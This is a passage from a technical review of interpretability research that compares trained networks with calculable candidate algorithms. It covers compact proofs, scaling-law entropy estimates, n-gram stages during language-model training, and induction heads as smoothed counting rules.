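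As different networks grokked modular addition, their cores all came to rotate, but at different frequencies. Under continued weight decay, the networks added frequencies, which enlarged the cores from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but Schiffman had to remove more and more dimensions to reduce accuracy to chance. As in the example of units A and B, but on a larger scale, many parts of the network could each perform the task. Finding a rotating core probably wouldn't distinguish a clock from a pizza either, since both place numbers on circles.

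The method also works on some behaviours of language models. Schiffman found a single direction in each of six models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, that controls whether a verb agrees with a singular or a plural subject. Reversing that direction made the model choose the other verb form.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm itself. They create variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always are, and 1 if they are only half the time, as would happen by chance.

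To test the score, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants, all with at least 96% accuracy. Variants of the same algorithm had high scores with each other. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting ones. The score can therefore distinguish algorithms that give nearly the same answers, and it reflects how closely related they are.

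Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on working out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. Earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The families also differ in architecture and training data, which may account for part of the gap. The method does not entirely avoid the problem of multiple circuits, because someone must first decide which parts of a language model are outside the circuit and safe to alter.

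### Bounds calculated from the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove how well that network performs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Their explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the input contains 40 and three 30s, the 40 gets practically all the attention, but with three 39s, it gets only about 53%. An idealised algorithm that copies the largest number after attending only to that number never makes a mistake, but whether the trained network is right when the largest numbers are close together depends on its weights.

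A proof in this framework consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number cannot be higher than the network's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. Shorter programs use the explanation to skip cases and treat anything it leaves out as having the worst possible effect.

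For instance, the researchers proved that these transformers get an input right if they get certain simpler inputs right, each containing at most three different numbers. Checking only those takes about four million times less computation. Still shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and guarantee less:

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
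| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound the effects of smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores more cheaply | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

An analytic loss is exact for the candidate algorithm, but a trained network's loss can be higher or lower. Gross and colleagues calculate their bound from one network's weights, and it holds for that network even if the explanation is wrong. If the explanation is poor, the calculation relies more on worst-case assumptions, so the bound is weaker but still true.

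A loss comparison supports a mechanism by showing that two numbers are close, whereas a proof supports it by guaranteeing, with a short calculation, nearly the accuracy that the network actually has. The proof must be short because trying every input would give a perfect guarantee without explaining how the network works. Among proofs that reduced the attention scores to a single pattern, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the pattern better. The paper bounds accuracy, but Gross and colleagues say that extending the method to the logarithmic loss takes only a little more work. This would give an upper limit on a network's loss that researchers could plot beside the analytic losses.

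The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate in the proof. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and approximating the final product by one simple pattern leaves only a small error. But if a proof approximates each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, the calculated error is orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in practice.

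According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since applied compact proofs to modular addition and related operations, where more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. They wrote those proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the key bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes basing proofs on a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to break a model's activations into separate features.

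## Does the method work for language models trained on text?

Only part of the method works for language models trained on text. Researchers can calculate the losses of simple rules fitted to a body of text, and language models resemble these rules early in training. But nobody can calculate the lowest possible loss on text, and the training curves are mostly too smooth to show plateaus at the simple rules' losses.

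### The missing optimal loss

The excess-loss identity also applies to text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it to split a language model's expected loss into the entropy of the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the average KL divergence from the true distribution. But the entropy of text is unknown, so a measured loss cannot show that a model's predictions are nearly optimal.

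The usual substitute is extrapolation. Researchers train models of many sizes and fit a formula such as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so researchers treat it as an estimate of the entropy. The estimate can depend heavily on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on program code. One implied a substantial remaining loss and the other almost none.

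*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that the choice of E also affects the rest of the fit. Leaving E out changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two for six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The paper adds that researchers often can't get an accurate value of E until they have fitted the whole curve, so E is not an independent check on that curve.

Measured losses give an upper limit on the entropy, though this limit may be well above the true value. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies the limit separately at each context length. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated from a guessing game that the uncertainty of English levels off after about 100 characters of context, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that language models' losses often still fall as the context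 grows to about 10,000 characters.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the best reference model, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte of text, and the extrapolated minimum loss was 0.593. If the extrapolation is right, the model's excess loss is 0.044 bits per byte. Pinsker's inequality then limits the probability the model misplaces when predicting the next byte to 12% on average. If the true entropy were 0.5 bits per byte, that limit would be 22%.

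Comparing two models is safer because the unknown entropy cancels out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682 on the same test, so its average divergence from the true distribution is 0.044 bits per byte larger than Kimi-K2-Base's.

### Tables fitted to the corpus

Researchers cannot calculate the optimal loss for natural text, but they can count how often each token occurs in a training corpus and which tokens follow it. The resulting unigram and bigram tables are fully specified candidates. They differ from the unigram and bigram rules for synthetic Markov chains, which count symbols in the current context, because a language model has to store the corpus statistics in its weights.

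Each table's loss on its own corpus is an entropy, which researchers can calculate as they would for a Markov chain. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) gives these entropies as 2.89 and 2.04 bits per byte for the Pile, the collection of text on which the Pythia models trained. Both values are far above the losses of current models, so they are relevant only early in training. The test texts differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

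Longer contexts don't provide an equally clear series of lower lines. Most long sequences of tokens occur only once in a corpus, so a table of raw counts predicts the token that follows them with certainty, and its loss on that corpus approaches zero as the context grows. On new text, its loss is infinite unless researchers smooth the counts, in which case the calculated loss depends on the smoothing method.

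### How models resemble the tables during training

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers and two LSTMs, with 37 to 109 million parameters, on books and Wikipedia articles. The KL divergence between each model's predictions and the unigram table fell early in training, then rose. The divergence from the bigram table did the same, but reached its minimum later.

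The later rise is important. Any model that improves at predicting text will become somewhat more like a unigram table, because the table predicts text better than a uniform guess does. But there is no obvious reason why a model that only moved towards the true distribution would move close to the unigram table and then away from it.

Losses on individual words provide further evidence. A uniform guess has a loss of 14.9 bits on every word, while the unigram table's loss varies by word. For many words, the model's loss first moved towards the table's value. "Lollipop" is so rare that the table predicts it worse than a uniform guess does, and the model temporarily got worse at predicting it, as it should if it was learning word frequencies. The average loss would hide this because improvements on common words outweigh it.

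Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on sequences sampled from the unigram and bigram tables. The distribution of this artificial text is known, so the lowest possible loss is its entropy, which is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text. The models' losses reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then generally fell.

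The rise suggests that the models had begun to use patterns in real text that the sampled text lacks. The researchers attribute the second fall to in-context learning, which lets a model identify unigram or bigram text from the sequence itself. In the largest model, the loss on bigram text began to decrease with position in the sequence only after step 8,000. Low loss on these sequences can therefore come from stored corpus statistics early in training and from adaptation to the context later.

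*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used a much larger set of rules. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens, and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For example, after "the tired dog", a rule can use every occurrence of "the" followed by any word and then "dog". Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories containing 480 million tokens. During training, the model's predictions first moved closer to those of the rules that use up to four tokens, then moved away from them, but kept moving closer to those of the rules that use six or seven.

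At the end of training, the closest rule and the TinyStories model gave the highest probability to the same token in 78% of cases. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. Both figures are inflated because Nguyen chose the closest rule separately for each prediction, after seeing what the model predicted. A single fixed rule that uses the longest available match agreed with the TinyStories model in 57% of cases. Nguyen says the results describe the predictions but do not explain them. Without a way to choose the rule in advance, the set of rules is not a candidate algorithm and has no analytic loss.

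Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the most extensive comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 saved models from different points in training, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They also trained transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern kind of recurrent network) on the same web text. They calculated the probability each saved model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences outside its training data.

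In every architecture, the log probabilities at first correlated most strongly with unigram statistics, then with statistics for longer and longer sequences, up to five words. As training continued, the correlation with statistics for shorter sequences fell further in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

Michaelov and colleagues combined a word's frequency, its five-word statistics and its similarity in meaning to the context. This combination accounted for 86–98% of the variation in log probabilities when word frequency had the most influence, and still accounted for at least half at the end of training. They refitted the weights for every saved model, so the combination is not a single rule with a calculated loss.

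A high correlation doesn't mean that the losses are equal either. Suppose the correct probabilities of four words are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If a model's probabilities are proportional to the square roots of these, its log probabilities correlate perfectly with the correct ones, but its loss is 1.09 nats instead of 1.00. The study is strong evidence that language models go through similar stages, but it doesn't show that their losses match those of the tables.

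### Why the training curve hides the stages

These studies compare predictions, or losses on particular words and artificial text, and do not show that the overall training loss pauses at the unigram or bigram value. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) write in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that loss curves are smooth for most of training, although a few changes, such as the formation of in-context learning circuits, can cause visible drops.

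Their explanation is that a language model learns many things at different times, and averaging the losses hides the separate drops. Suppose the loss from one skill is proportional to 1/(1 + (t/τ)⁴), where t is the training step and τ is the step by which that loss has halved. Two equally important skills with τ = 1,000 and τ = 100,000 would produce an obvious plateau, with the total loss falling by only about 1% of its initial value between steps 3,000 and 33,000.

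Now suppose there are eight skills, with τ doubling from each skill to the next, from 1,000 to 128,000. The middle of the curve would be almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the training step, with a slope that varies by only about 2%. The total would have no plateau, even though each skill still has its own sudden drop.

Chang and Bergen's results suggest that learning from text is spread out in this way. Word frequency accounted for 91–94% of the variation in when their models learned 611 common words, with frequent words learned first. Models probably learn bigram statistics in a similar order, because they can store common word pairs long before rare ones. On synthetic Markov chains, by contrast, one induction head improves predictions for every symbol at once, which helps produce a sharp drop in loss.

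Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the hidden drops by splitting up the loss. For each example, they estimate how much of the change in loss comes from movement of the weights in each of several directions. They then group examples whose losses change at similar times.

In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Only the curves for separate weight directions showed when the model learned to carry a digit. The researchers also report interpretable groups for English text. The method shows when something changed but does not supply a candidate algorithm or a calculated loss, so researchers still have to work out what the model learned.

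### Synthetic prompts for pretrained models

Another approach is to give a pretrained model a prompt generated by a known process instead of using its training text. Researchers can then calculate the correct probabilities, as in the wind tunnel experiments with small transformers. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* tried this on five commercial language models released in 2024 and 2025.

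The prompt described a one-to-one function on the integers from 0 to 15, listed up to seven of its values, such as f(3) = 9, and asked for another. The function was equally likely to be a random pairing of inputs with outputs or an involution, which swaps numbers in pairs. The query always asked for the value at a number that had already appeared as an output, such as f(9), which must equal 3 if the function is an involution.

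As the number of examples grew, the models' predictions became less uncertain and their implied probability of an involution moved in the right direction. The numerical agreement was poor:

| Model | Average error in the probability of an involution | Average entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.07 |
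| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.004 | 0.011 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest entropy error of the five but the highest error in the probability of an involution. Always answering 50% would estimate that probability at least as well, which again shows that entropy alone is a weak test.

Part of the gap comes from the measurements. For the OpenAI models, the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens, so they spread the remaining probability evenly over other answers. For the Claude and Gemini models, they estimated each distribution from 20 sampled answers. If a model chose uniformly among 12 answers, an entropy estimated from 20 samples would be too low by about 0.4 bits on average, nearly as much as Claude's reported error.

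A more basic problem is that the prompt didn't mention involutions or the 50% chance of getting one. The small transformer could learn this prior from its training data, but the commercial models could not. Suppose the first four examples include one reciprocal pair, such as f(3) = 9 and f(9) = 3, which makes the evidence about 20 to 1 in favour of an involution. Someone who started at 50% should be 95% confident that the function is an involution, and their next prediction should have an entropy of 0.41 bits. Someone who started at 10% should be only 69% confident, with an entropy of 1.83 bits. Both are following Bayes' rule, but the paper's measure would give the second person an error of 1.4 bits. The results therefore show that the models' predictions differ from those of one particular Bayesian predictor, but they don't show that the models update incorrectly.

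When the researchers also asked three of the models to reason step by step, accuracy was 6–9%, about the same as guessing among the unused outputs. GPT-4o's direct next-token probabilities gave the right answer 21% of the time. The researchers treat this difference as suggestive because they used only one prompt template and a small sample.

### Induction heads as smoothed counting rules

Rare contexts also affect which candidate a researcher should use for in-context predictions. A rule that counts only exact matches has few to count when a long context seldom repeats. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction head can also use partial matches, much as older language models combined statistics from contexts of different lengths.

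In their analysis, the head compares the most recent k symbols with every earlier stretch of k symbols. In the simplest version, a stretch with r matching symbols gets a weight of e^(βr), where β controls how much each match adds to the weight. The prediction is the weighted average of the symbols that followed those stretches. When β is very large, only exact matches count, which gives the ordinary counting rule.

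For example, suppose k is 2 and the context contains one exact match, followed by C; four stretches with one matching symbol, each followed by D; and ten stretches with no matching symbols, each followed by E. The counting rule gives C a probability of 100%. With β = 2, the weights are 54.6 for the exact match, 7.4 for each partial match and 1 for each of the others, so the probabilities are 58% for C, 31% for D and 11% for E.

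A special token at the start of the sequence allows another kind of smoothing. If the head gives this token a fixed weight and the token stands for all symbols equally, this adds a constant to every count, as the add-one estimate does. With five possible symbols and 1 added to each count, C would have a probability of 2/6, or 33%.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic chains with five symbols, in which each symbol depends on the two before it. When the program drew every row of probabilities independently, adding a constant to the counts gave the optimal predictions, and transformers with a start token came close to them. Without the token, the transformers relied on partial matches.

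In another task, contexts that ended in the same symbol had similar probabilities, and the trained transformers did better than every add-a-constant rule in the comparison. A hand-built network with only two adjustable matching strengths did as well as the transformers. The attention patterns showed the predicted partial matching, with more weight on a match in the latest symbol than in the one before it.

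For a loss comparison, "the trigram rule" is an incomplete description of a candidate until the researcher specifies how it handles rare contexts. A network could have an induction head and still have a loss that differs from the calculated loss of a rule that uses only exact matches. The idea suits text, where long contexts rarely repeat, but D'Angelo and colleagues tested it only on synthetic sequences and left large models and natural text to future work.
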